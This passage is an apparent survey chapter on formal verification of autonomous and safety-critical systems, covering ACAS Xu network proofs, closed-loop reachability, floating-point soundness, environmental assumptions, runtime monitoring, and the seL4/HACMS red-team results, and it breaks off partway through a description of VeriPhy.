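All of these properties concern a single advisory. The system's purpose is to keep two aircraft apart, which also depends on how the aircraft responds and on every later advisory. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*.

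They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. They could then run a network on each relevant grid point instead of analysing its neurons. Their search started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. It worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the next state. If the search reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it had found a complete encounter that ended in a near-collision.

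Bak and Tran modeled conditions easier than real flight, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and immediately. The search still found near-collisions, usually within a minute. When they replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft again came too close.

In one encounter, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path.

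The slow aircraft shows why an encounter can be unsafe even when each decision is correct. Every advisory can satisfy the rule "turn when an intruder is ahead" even if the turn comes too late. Proving a property of one output doesn't establish where the aircraft will be afterwards, or whether a later advisory will undo the first.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical separation was changing, and about seven ended in a near-collision. The fastest aircraft in those near-collisions was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision at 964 feet per second.

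They then narrowed the conditions to aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and proved the system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers the version that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. Both the proof and the failures concern an early prototype, so neither shows whether a later version is safe.

Checks on single outputs can still prove a closed loop safe if they are derived from a proof about the system's motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Earlier researchers had proved which advisories keep the aircraft safe in a model of flight. A verifier can then check that the network gives only those advisories. Each permitted advisory leaves the aircraft in a state where another permitted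 one is available, so a network that passes this check keeps the aircraft safe throughout the flight in the model.

The method proved the networks safe for level flight when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", taking about 20 minutes for each. It also found an unsafe advisory in another case, where a network switched from advising a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute to advising a descent at that rate.

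Designers can also keep part of the original table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid of a network and a lookup table for the same family of systems. The hybrid is meant to combine the network's small size with the table's provable correctness.

### Following the loop forwards

Verifiers for other neural controllers often work forwards from a box of possible starting states. They calculate a box that contains every state the system could reach in the next step, and repeat this for a fixed number of steps. If no box touches a forbidden state, the system is safe up to that time in the model. If one box also lies entirely inside the goal, the system is sure to reach the goal.

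The boxes usually include states that the system can't reach. If the reachable states form a thin diagonal strip, for example, the box around the strip has corners that the system can't reach, but the next calculation starts from those corners too. After enough steps, the box may touch a forbidden state, and the proof then fails even though the real system would never reach that state.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a verifier that limits this growth by applying branch and bound to the network and the physics together, across several steps. They tested it on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition. Four had false specifications, which cannot be proved. CLIPPER proved six of the other eight, more than any tool they compared it with.

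| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10.0 s |
| TORA 1 (an oscillating mechanism) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not proved | Not proved |
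| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not proved | Not proved |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. Docking has only four, and no tool could verify it. Akinwande and colleagues think CLIPPER is slow on the unicycle and navigation tasks because the set of reachable states rotates as the vehicle turns, and upright boxes fit a rotated set badly.

These proofs are about models that move in discrete steps, so they don't cover what happens between steps or after the last one. The cruise-control proof, for example, doesn't rule out a crash at step 51.

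### Letting training propose the proof

Engineers need an invariant to show that a neural controller is safe indefinitely. Inventing one by hand is hard for a complicated controller, but they can train a second network to represent a candidate. If a verifier confirms that the candidate is an invariant, the second network is a certificate of safety.

A safety certificate can be a barrier function like the one in the car's safety filter. Here, though, the verifier has to show that the network's own commands always keep the system in the safe set without correction.

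A certificate for reaching a target is usually a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. It therefore provides the kind of measure of remaining work required to prove liveness properties.

The two-neuron network above can serve as a certificate, because its output y is the distance from the centre of the path, |x|. Suppose the robot's controller halves this distance at every step, but a bump in the floor can then add as much as 0.2 metres. The robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre, so the barrier function is 1 − |x|. If the robot is within 1 metre, its distance after the next step is at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres. A robot that starts on the path therefore never leaves it.

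The distance |x| also works as a Lyapunov function, but only while the robot is more than 0.4 metres from the centre. Closer in, a bump can add more distance than the controller removes. The proof therefore shows only that the robot approaches the band within 0.4 metres of the centre. If bumps could add 0.6 metres, the next distance could be 1.1 metres and the safety proof would fail as well.

With a realistic system, the procedure runs in a loop:

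1. Training adjusts the certificate, and sometimes the controller too, until the conditions hold on a sample of states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state where they fail.
3. If it finds one, training continues with that state as a new example. If it finds none, the certificate is valid.

Nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier rejects a false certificate. However, a failed search doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, because there may be a valid certificate that training didn't find.

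The 2026 competition included a set of safety certificates called cersyve for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query combined the controller, the certificate and the system's motion into a single network. Three tools settled all 12 queries under rules that limit the total time for a set to six hours. Six certificates were valid and six had counterexamples, so checking them was necessary.

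Another set used Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor flying in two dimensions. Two tools settled all 80 queries, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool proved any of them. To make the queries easier, the researchers who set them had replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs apply only to this approximation, and extending them to the original equations would also require a bound on the difference between the two.

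### When the input is a camera image

In all of these examples, engineers can state the input region in numbers, such as "distance below 2,000 feet and speed above 500 feet per second". A camera image may contain 150,000 numbers, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a runway or a pedestrian. A verifier therefore can't check that the network recognizes every pedestrian, so researchers prove something narrower.

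**Small changes to known images.** A verifier can prove that a network's answer for a labelled photograph stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a given amount. Ladner and colleagues describe such queries for a network with 138 million parameters. Some queries alter a single pixel, and others alter the whole image.

Even this is hard to prove for large changes. One set of networks in the competition was trained to classify small photographs with a method designed to make proofs easier. One of these networks classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% were both correct and robust when each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. A similar network trained for larger changes classified 57.2% correctly, and the proofs covered only 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255.

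A change of 8/255 is barely visible, whereas fog or low sun can alter most of an image. The proof also relies on the network's original answer being correct. For example, the competition's queries for an object detector test whether at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. A proof of this doesn't help a pedestrian whom the detector missed in the original image.

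Engineers can instead use **a model of the camera**, which describes how the image changes when the camera moves. The competition's MetaRoom queries use a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to work out what each pixel could show after a small movement. The tools then check whether the network still gives an object the same label. The best tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, proving 93 and finding counterexamples to 6. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers in 10 microseconds. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) also models geometric changes to images, but for networks that control a machine.

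The model can be another neural network. In one set of queries, a generator network distorts handwritten digits, and a verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. The input region covers only the few numbers that control the distortion. Six tools settled all 72 queries.

The same idea could work for an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A generator would turn the aircraft's position and heading into an image, the vision network would turn the image back into an estimate of position, and the controller would steer. Joined together, they form a single network with only a few inputs, which a closed-loop verifier might be able to handle. The proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce, so it would not apply to a snowy runway if the generator cannot produce images of snow.

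Engineers can also measure the vision network's errors to get a statistical bound, then prove the controller safe for any error within that bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses the second step, verifying a controller when the estimate of the machine's state is uncertain.

Suppose the vision network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and its error is below 1 metre on all 3,000 images in a random sample. The engineers can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of images cause a larger error. At 20 images a second, an error rate of 0.1% would still mean a large error every 50 seconds on average. Errors may also come in runs, because glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. The bound applies only if the aircraft meets the same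 conditions as the sample, and papers seldom state this kind of assumption about sensing.

Sonar images raise the same difficulty. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable using networks that label sonar data. Its developers verified the networks and some aspects of the closed loop separately. They also used simulation and methods that recalculate the reachable states as conditions change during the mission.

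### When rounding breaks the proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer using the common 32-bit floating-point format gets 0, because the format can't store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. If the computer subtracts before adding, it gets 1. The order of additions can vary between processors, and even between runs on the same one, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

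Researchers have known for years that rounding in floating-point arithmetic can make a proof wrong. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their verifier, Reluplex, used rounded arithmetic, so its results were not guaranteed to be correct. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) how to search for inputs that contradict a verifier's claims. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a result that is correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic can be false for the network that actually runs. All the verifiers they tested failed on networks designed to exploit this difference.

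*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. It tests a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. The certifier calculates an upper limit L on how quickly the network's scores can change with its input. If the winning score leads every other score by more than Lε, no input change of size ε can alter the answer.

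Murray found false certificates for ordinary networks, but only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search at the sizes people normally use found none. But when Murray deliberately altered a network's weights to magnify the rounding, 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. The network's accuracy on test images fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so ordinary testing would probably not have raised suspicion. In a similarly altered network for colour photographs, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Rounding is therefore a more serious concern if the network comes from a supplier the engineers can't trust.

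Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires a lead that covers this as well as Lε. Murray checked the theory behind the new method in the theorem prover Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate, unverified Python version.

Bak and Tran's method for ACAS Xu avoids part of the problem because it runs the network on each grid point and so includes the rounding. This works only if the aircraft's computer rounds the same way as the computer that ran the check.

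The competition has changed its rules in response. Until 2026, a counterexample could miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Now the counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the result against another tool's proof.

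Verifiers can have ordinary bugs too. Even the winner of the 2026 competition gave one incorrect answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. A modern verifier is too large and complicated to prove correct, so some researchers have it produce a proof, which a much smaller program can then check. Others took the same approach to show that a planning problem has no solution.

In a proof for the two-neuron network, if x is zero or more, a forbidden output would require y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5. Together these give 1.5 ≤ 1, which is impossible. A proof for a larger network lists the cases and the inequalities to combine in each, so the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

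The verifier Marabou produces proofs of this kind. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a language that let them calculate exactly and prove the checker correct. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), this was the first certified proof checker for neural networks. *PICID* (2025) describes a version of Marabou that tests each part of its proof before writing it down. If a part fails, Marabou passes it to a slower but numerically more stable solver.

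The competition's organisers hope eventually to require such proofs from every tool. A checked proof protects engineers from a faulty verifier, but it still covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. To apply the proof to the network that runs on the machine, engineers need a separate bound on rounding error, such as Murray's.

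## What must be true of the real environment for a guarantee to hold?

A proof has to make assumptions about things like how slippery a floor will be next winter or how fast somebody will walk into a robot's path, because engineers can't calculate them. Engineers can, however, calculate how far rounding could move a result, because they know how the computer does arithmetic.

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 5 m/s. Its brakes start to act 0.2 seconds after it detects an obstacle and then slow it at 4 m/s². The robot covers 5 × 0.2 = 1 metre before it starts braking and 5²/(2 × 4) = 3.125 metres while it brakes, so it needs 4.125 metres to stop. An engineer proves that the robot always stops in time for a stationary obstacle at least that far away.

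After somebody mops the floor, the brakes can slow the robot at only 2 m/s². Braking now takes 6.25 metres, and the whole stop takes 7.25 metres. If the robot detects a crate 4.125 metres away, it has 3.125 metres left after the delay, and it hits the crate at √(5² − 2 × 2 × 3.125), or about 3.5 m/s, with half of its kinetic energy left. The proof is still valid, as it was for the smaller robot on the wet floor.

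### The kinds of assumption

The same proof depends on much more than grip. Each row below changes one condition and leaves the others as the engineer assumed.

| Kind | What the proof assumes | One way it fails | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | The floor has enough grip for braking at 4 m/s² | Water halves the grip | 3.5 m/s |
| Actuators | The brakes act fully after 0.2 s | The brake fluid needs another 0.14 s to build up pressure | 2.4 m/s |
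| Sensing | The measured distance is exact | The scanner reads half a metre too far | 2.0 m/s |
| Perception | The software recognizes every obstacle | It mistakes a grey crate for floor | 5.0 m/s |
| Timing | The controller runs on schedule | Another program delays it by 0.2 s | 2.8 m/s |
| Other agents | The obstacle stays still | A person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Starting state | The robot has at least 4.125 m when the controller takes over | An operator hands over control 3 m from a shelf | 3.0 m/s |
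| Faults | At least one of the two brakes works | Both brakes lose power together | 5.0 m/s |

The brake delay is realistic. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.14 seconds between command and response in the hydraulic unit of a car brake.

An assumption that holds in one setting can also fail in another. Farrell and colleagues describe drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS signal, and a project on grasping space debris in which physical hardware had limits that did not appear in simulation.

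All the failures in the table concern things an engineer could have put in the model. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) gives examples that are harder to anticipate. A car might have to drive faster than it ever did in training. A lane-following system might encounter snow, which its camera can detect but its designers gave it no way to represent. A car near a volcano might have no sensor that can tell lava from rock. More training might help with the speed, but telling lava from rock would require a new sensor. CIRCA's tests for states it did not plan for have a similar limit.

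### Which assumptions do researchers state?

For their November 2025 survey, Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They assigned each assumption one or more of 14 tags, making 637 assignments in total, and sorted the tags into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | The form of the equations; how closely the model fits the machine | 53.8% |
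| External constraints | Surroundings, people, faults, ready-made tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | Motion, actuators, timing, starting states | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | Noise, delays, missed detections | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than behind performance guarantees. A robot can't avoid an obstacle it doesn't detect, so many of these papers probably rely on an unstated assumption of good perception. Li and colleagues point to Yang and Ozay as an exception. Yang and Ozay's safety proof explicitly assumes a limit on how many measurements the sensor may lose in any stretch of a given length.

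Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only if the system starts in a region the researchers specify. Some such restriction is unavoidable, as with the car two feet from the wall. But readers may wrongly assume the guarantee holds everywhere, or compare two controllers whose starting regions barely overlap. Li and colleagues ask researchers to report the region's shape and size, and how the guarantee changes if the region grows.

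The percentages may not hold for the field beyond these 104 papers. Li and colleagues chose papers by keyword and required an explicit guarantee, so they expect their sample to contain too much work on modelling and verification and too little on perception and deployment. They also left out research on human interaction, scheduling and security. They tagged the assumptions by hand and may have put some assumptions about sensing under their broadest tag, "system abstraction". Some papers may also omit assumptions that their researchers checked, because of page limits.

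A count of tags doesn't measure importance either. One false assumption about perception can defeat a proof that states ten modelling assumptions correctly.

### How much risk can a proof rule out?

The chance that an assumption fails limits how small a risk the proof can support. Let A be the statement that all the assumptions hold during a given hour. The chance of a catastrophe in that hour is then

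P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | A true) × P(A true) + P(catastrophe | A false) × P(A false)

The proof makes the first product zero. In the second, P(catastrophe | A false) is unknown, but it can't exceed 1. Therefore

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(A false)

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) splits the risk of software failure in the same way. Fault-free software never fails, so the risk is the chance that the software has a fault multiplied by the chance that faulty software fails.

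Aviation shows how demanding a target can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an "extremely improbable" failure condition as one not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers usually translate this into one occurrence per billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from aiming for fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, and assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one.

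If an assumption may fail in one hour out of every 100,000, the proof alone can only limit the risk to one catastrophe per 100,000 hours. That is 10,000 times the aviation target of one per billion hours. To meet the target, engineers need evidence that the assumption fails far less often, or that at most one failure in 10,000 leads to catastrophe. The first kind of evidence is hard to get from testing, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

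The one-in-100,000 figure is an upper bound on how often catastrophes will happen. The wet floor matters only if the robot has to stop while the floor is wet. There may be nothing in the way, the nearest crate may be 20 metres off, or a bumper switch may cut the power first. The true risk could be thousands of times lower, but the proof provides no evidence of that because it covers only the hours in which the assumptions hold.

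If there are several assumptions, the bound adds their chances of failing. If eight assumptions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, at least one of them fails in no more than one hour out of 12,500, even if the failures are related. If a floor stays wet for ten hours, the assumption that it is dry is false in all ten. The calculation leaves out any assumption that nobody listed, and past failure rates are a poor guide if an attacker can break an assumption on purpose.

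### Designing for the worst case

The simplest remedy is to weaken the assumption and redo the proof with braking of 2 m/s². The guarantee then covers the wet floor, but the robot must either keep 7.25 metres clear instead of 4.125 or keep the original distance and slow to 3.6 m/s.

Margins for different assumptions also add up. A robot that allows for the wet floor, a delay of 0.4 seconds and a scanner error of half a metre needs 8.75 metres of clearance, although the three problems may never occur together. If ice limits braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 13.5 metres even with no other problem. The engineer has to decide how bad the conditions can get before the guarantee no longer applies, and the proof can't provide that limit.

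### Testing the model against the machine

Measurements can show how large a margin needs to be. An ordinary model predicts one outcome, such as a curve of braking force over time. Engineers can add uncertainty to the model so that it predicts a range of outcomes, then adjust the range until it contains everything they measured. If the range also contains everything the machine will do in the future, a safety proof about the model also applies to the machine.

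Lützow and colleagues did this with the car brake on a test bench. They ran eight tests with the same disc and pads, including wet, corroded and hot conditions. Ordinary models fitted to single tests differed considerably, and one fitted to six tests together made much larger errors. The model with uncertainty was also built from six tests, and its range contained all the measurements from those six and the two held back.

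Two successful checks are weak evidence, and a formula in the paper shows how weak. If engineers adjust p bounds to fit n tests, the average chance that the range will contain a new test is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

The brake model has six adjustable bounds and six tests, so the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A 99% guarantee would take 599 tests, and reducing the chance of a miss to one in a billion would take about six billion. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. They also stress that the guarantee covers only new tests under conditions like those already recorded.

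Even a software update can change those conditions. When the researchers doubled one setting in the pressure controller, the brake responded faster, and the measurements left the predicted range between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the range to include the new test without starting again. Until engineers have data from the changed machine, they can only widen the range by judgement, with no statistical guarantee.

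Engineers can also test parts separately. Lützow and colleagues proved that if the model of each part covers that part's behaviour, the combined model covers the whole system, including feedback loops. This lets a manufacturer start testing before the full machine exists, but the combined model usually allows a wider range of behaviour than one fitted to the whole machine.

A range can contain the measurement at every instant and still be unable to reproduce the whole sequence. Containing each measurement is enough for a rule such as "never enter the office", but a rule about order, such as "do not unload until the truck has stopped", requires reproducing the sequence. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) presents ConfID, a method that can fit a model to either standard. ConfID can also require the model to reproduce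 the machine's internal states, which supports more kinds of proof. For a simulated quadrotor, this strictest standard made the range about 1.7 times as wide in each direction.

ConfID can attach a confidence level to its result. For a simulated pendulum with five adjustable bounds, 500 recorded runs are enough to show that the model covers at least 95% of new runs, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the recorded sample was misleading. Guaranteeing 98% coverage takes about 1,160 runs. On measurements from a large industrial robot arm, models fitted to 200 short recordings covered about 98% of new ones. These guarantees also lapse if the operating conditions change.

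Some controllers estimate the disturbance while they run. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) describes tests on a physical robot arm that had to stay within 0.3 metres along one axis. With an ordinary barrier filter, the arm crossed the limit. Adding an estimate of the disturbance helped, but the arm still crossed the limit because the estimate was sometimes wrong. A third version added a bound on the estimate's error, set at 90% confidence and updated during operation. This bound was narrower than a fixed one calculated beforehand, so the filter could be less conservative. However, a barrier filter's proof assumes a bound that is certain to hold, which 90% confidence does not provide.

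### Accepting a stated chance of failure

Suppose measurements show that the warehouse robot can brake at 4 m/s² or more in 99% of emergency stops, and at 2 m/s² or more in 99.99%. If the guarantee's other assumptions hold, a clear distance of 4.125 metres gives the robot at least a 99% chance of stopping in time, and 7.25 metres gives it at least a 99.99% chance. Over 1,000 emergency stops, this means an average of at most ten collisions at the shorter distance and at most 0.1 at the longer one.

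The manager can now compare the cost of extra space with the cost of collisions, as long as future floors resemble the measured ones.

Tests on a physical machine can show whether a safety rate measured in simulation also holds there. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trained a navigation policy with a limit on its worst outcomes, analysed the policy's possible commands after training, and then ran 500 trials on a wheeled robot. The robot completed its task in 90.0% of the trials, compared with 98.3% in simulation, but its safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1% in simulation. The laboratory had the same layout as the simulation, so the trials tested the effects of sensor noise and slow actuators but not of an unfamiliar building.

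### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can also have the machine check a proof's assumptions as it runs. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) tries this with Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving cars. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that the car stays in a narrow band around the arc to its next target point and arrives at close to the planned speed. The proof requires a suitable starting state, a target close to the arc the car is steering along, and accelerations of no more than 1.5 m/s² in either direction.

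Ishii then ran Autoware on 163 routes in each of two simulators and checked these conditions in the recorded data, one short stretch of driving at a time. The results below allow an error of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

| Stretch of driving | Basic simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the starting condition | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met every condition and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
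| Met every condition but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a later condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a later condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Every stretch that met all the conditions reached its target, at every tolerance Ishii tried. The proof doesn't imply this test result, because it shows only that some sequence of commands reaches the target, not that Autoware will choose it. The conditions were false surprisingly often. The experiment limited the controller's acceleration commands to 1 m/s², but the logs contained values of up to 2.5 m/s².

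When Ishii made the monitor stricter by reducing the allowed position error to 0.05 metres, the share of driving stretches that met every condition and reached the target fell to 63.9% in the basic simulator and 43.7% in the detailed one. Ishii ran all the checks after the drives, so they could not have stopped a car. Ishii considers the checks fast enough to run on the road but leaves that for later work.

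Somebody also has to decide what a broken assumption means for the claim that the machine is safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, by Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), proposes linking each monitor to the part of the written safety argument that relies on the assumption it checks, so that an alarm would reopen that part for review. The researchers applied the design stage of this scheme to a nuclear inspection robot but have not yet carried out the monitoring stage.

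*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying which assumption each monitor checks, which signal it uses, how often that signal updates, what threshold triggers an alarm, what response must follow and by when, and who must resolve the problem. It warns that monitors can fail because of gaps in coverage, old data, wrong thresholds, interruptions or too many alerts.

Each of those requirements adds its own assumption. For example, a monitor for the wet floor has to measure grip before an emergency, which the warehouse robot could do by tapping its brakes for a tenth of a second every five seconds. A tap takes 0.4 m/s off the robot's speed on a dry floor but only 0.2 m/s on the wet floor, so the speed sensor must be accurate enough to distinguish the two. The robot also covers about 25 metres between taps, so the monitor is reliable only if those 25 metres are no more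 slippery than the last spot it tested. If the monitor detects a wet floor, the robot must finish slowing to 3.6 m/s before it needs to stop.

The response can have hidden assumptions too. Wray and colleagues give the example of a drone that returns to base when it meets something unfamiliar. They point out that its designers had to guess which situations should trigger the return and whether returning would be right. The mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe retraces its path if it loses its signal, which works only if the path is still clear.

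A monitor is still worth having if its assumptions are easier to support than the one it checks. Suppose the floor assumption fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures but prevents a collision in every other case. The bound on risk falls to one collision in 100 million hours, still ten times too high for the aviation target. The engineer must also measure the miss rate on wet floors, because a camera that looks for puddles might work well in dry-weather tests and then fog up in the same damp air that made the floor slippery.

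## Does a proof about a design carry over to the software and hardware that run it?

Even on a dry floor with an accurate scanner, a computer fault can make the robot break the stopping rule that an engineer proved safe. The proof covers a mathematical control law, but the brakes respond to an electrical signal. Several steps turn the control law into that signal, and the guarantee applies to the robot's braking only if all of them work correctly.

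| Link | What it must preserve | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The code permits only commands that the control law permits | A programmer types "<" instead of ">" |
| Compiled code | The machine code behaves as the source code does | A compiler bug removes a check |
| Operating system | Other programs can't change the controller's memory or use up its time | A camera program overwrites the stored distance |
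| Processor | Every instruction gives the right result within the assumed time | One bit in memory flips |
| Driver and actuator | The brakes carry out the command that the controller chose | The driver sends the command in the wrong units |

The nuclear-inspection robot described earlier runs a Python version of a program that its developers verified in Dafny, so the proof does not directly cover the code the robot runs.

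### What the seL4 proofs cover

Critical software often shares a computer with unverified software. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is supposed to keep the two apart, but ordinary kernels are large and have bugs. An attacker who takes over a drone's camera program may be able to use such a bug to reach the flight controls.

seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C that its developers proved correct in Isabelle. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that designing and writing it took two person-years and proving it took eleven more. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of C. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the main results:

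- The C code does only what the kernel's specification allows.
- A program can't change data unless the system's access policy permits it, whatever code the program runs.
- A program can't learn about another program without permission, except possibly by timing how long things take.
- On one family of processors, ARMv7, the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

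These properties keep programs isolated from each other, but they don't ensure that any program makes good decisions. seL4 may still meet its specification when the flight software steers a helicopter into a hill.

The proofs also had gaps below the C code. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) lists three: nobody had yet verified how the kernel starts up, the model simplified the processor's caches and memory-management hardware, and the proofs didn't rule out leaks through timing.

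### HACMS and the Little Bird helicopter

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme aimed to protect vehicles from remote attackers who knew everything about the design, including the source code. To limit the task, it assumed the hardware was correct.

DARPA first gave a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. The hackers took over a small quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer. They also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

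Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, writing much of it in Ivory, a language designed to rule out common memory errors. Fisher and colleagues report proofs that the software is free of memory errors, that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives. The last is a liveness property with no deadline, and it does not cover messages that never arrive because someone is jamming the radio. The red team had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and failed to break in.

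Boeing's engineers did most of the work on Little Bird themselves. They started with its mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the camera, and changed it in stages:

1. They ran the existing software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. This added no security but made the next stage possible.
2. They split the software between several virtual machines, with only the necessary channels between them.
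3. They replaced the most critical parts, such as communications and encryption, with new programs that run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, where they expected it to have vulnerabilities.
4. They assessed the security of the whole system from the isolation between the parts and the evidence for each part.

This time DARPA also gave the red team full administrator access to the Linux partition, as though an attack on the camera had already succeeded. The team could destroy the camera software, but in six weeks it could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. In February 2017, Little Bird flew a mission with a safety pilot aboard while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems were compromised, but the helicopter flew safely.

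The proof covered only the isolation, and the helicopter itself was evaluated by testing. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the argument connecting the kernel proofs to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The camera could also send false data through its permitted channel, and protection against that depended on checks in the mission software.

DARPA's *HACMS* case study concludes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack" but adds that vulnerabilities remained in the programme's vehicles. Some were in communications, much of which the programme had declared out of scope. Others arose because users thought a tool guaranteed more than it did.

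The remaining problems included weak specifications. The red team got one aircraft to leave its permitted area and could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software poorly modeled how fast the vehicle could slow down. This was the same braking assumption, but now an attacker was looking for cases where it was false. An isolation proof would not help, because every program could stay within its own memory while the vehicle hit the obstacle.

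Fisher says in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the programme's success led to a clause in a US defence act directing the Department of Defense to study the programme's methods.

### VeriPhy: from a motion proof to machine code

Most of the HACMS proofs were about software rather than motion. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) explains how the monitor-compiling tool mentioned earlier carries a proof about motion down to machine code. In its example, a small wheeled robot may keep driving only if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least εV, where V is its top speed and ε is the longest time between decisions. With V at 25 centimetres per second and ε at 0.22 seconds, that distance is 5.5 centimetres. If the robot is any closer, it must stop, and the model assumes it stops instantly.

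VeriPhy takes the model through these stages, with a proof for each:

1. The engineer proves the model safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.
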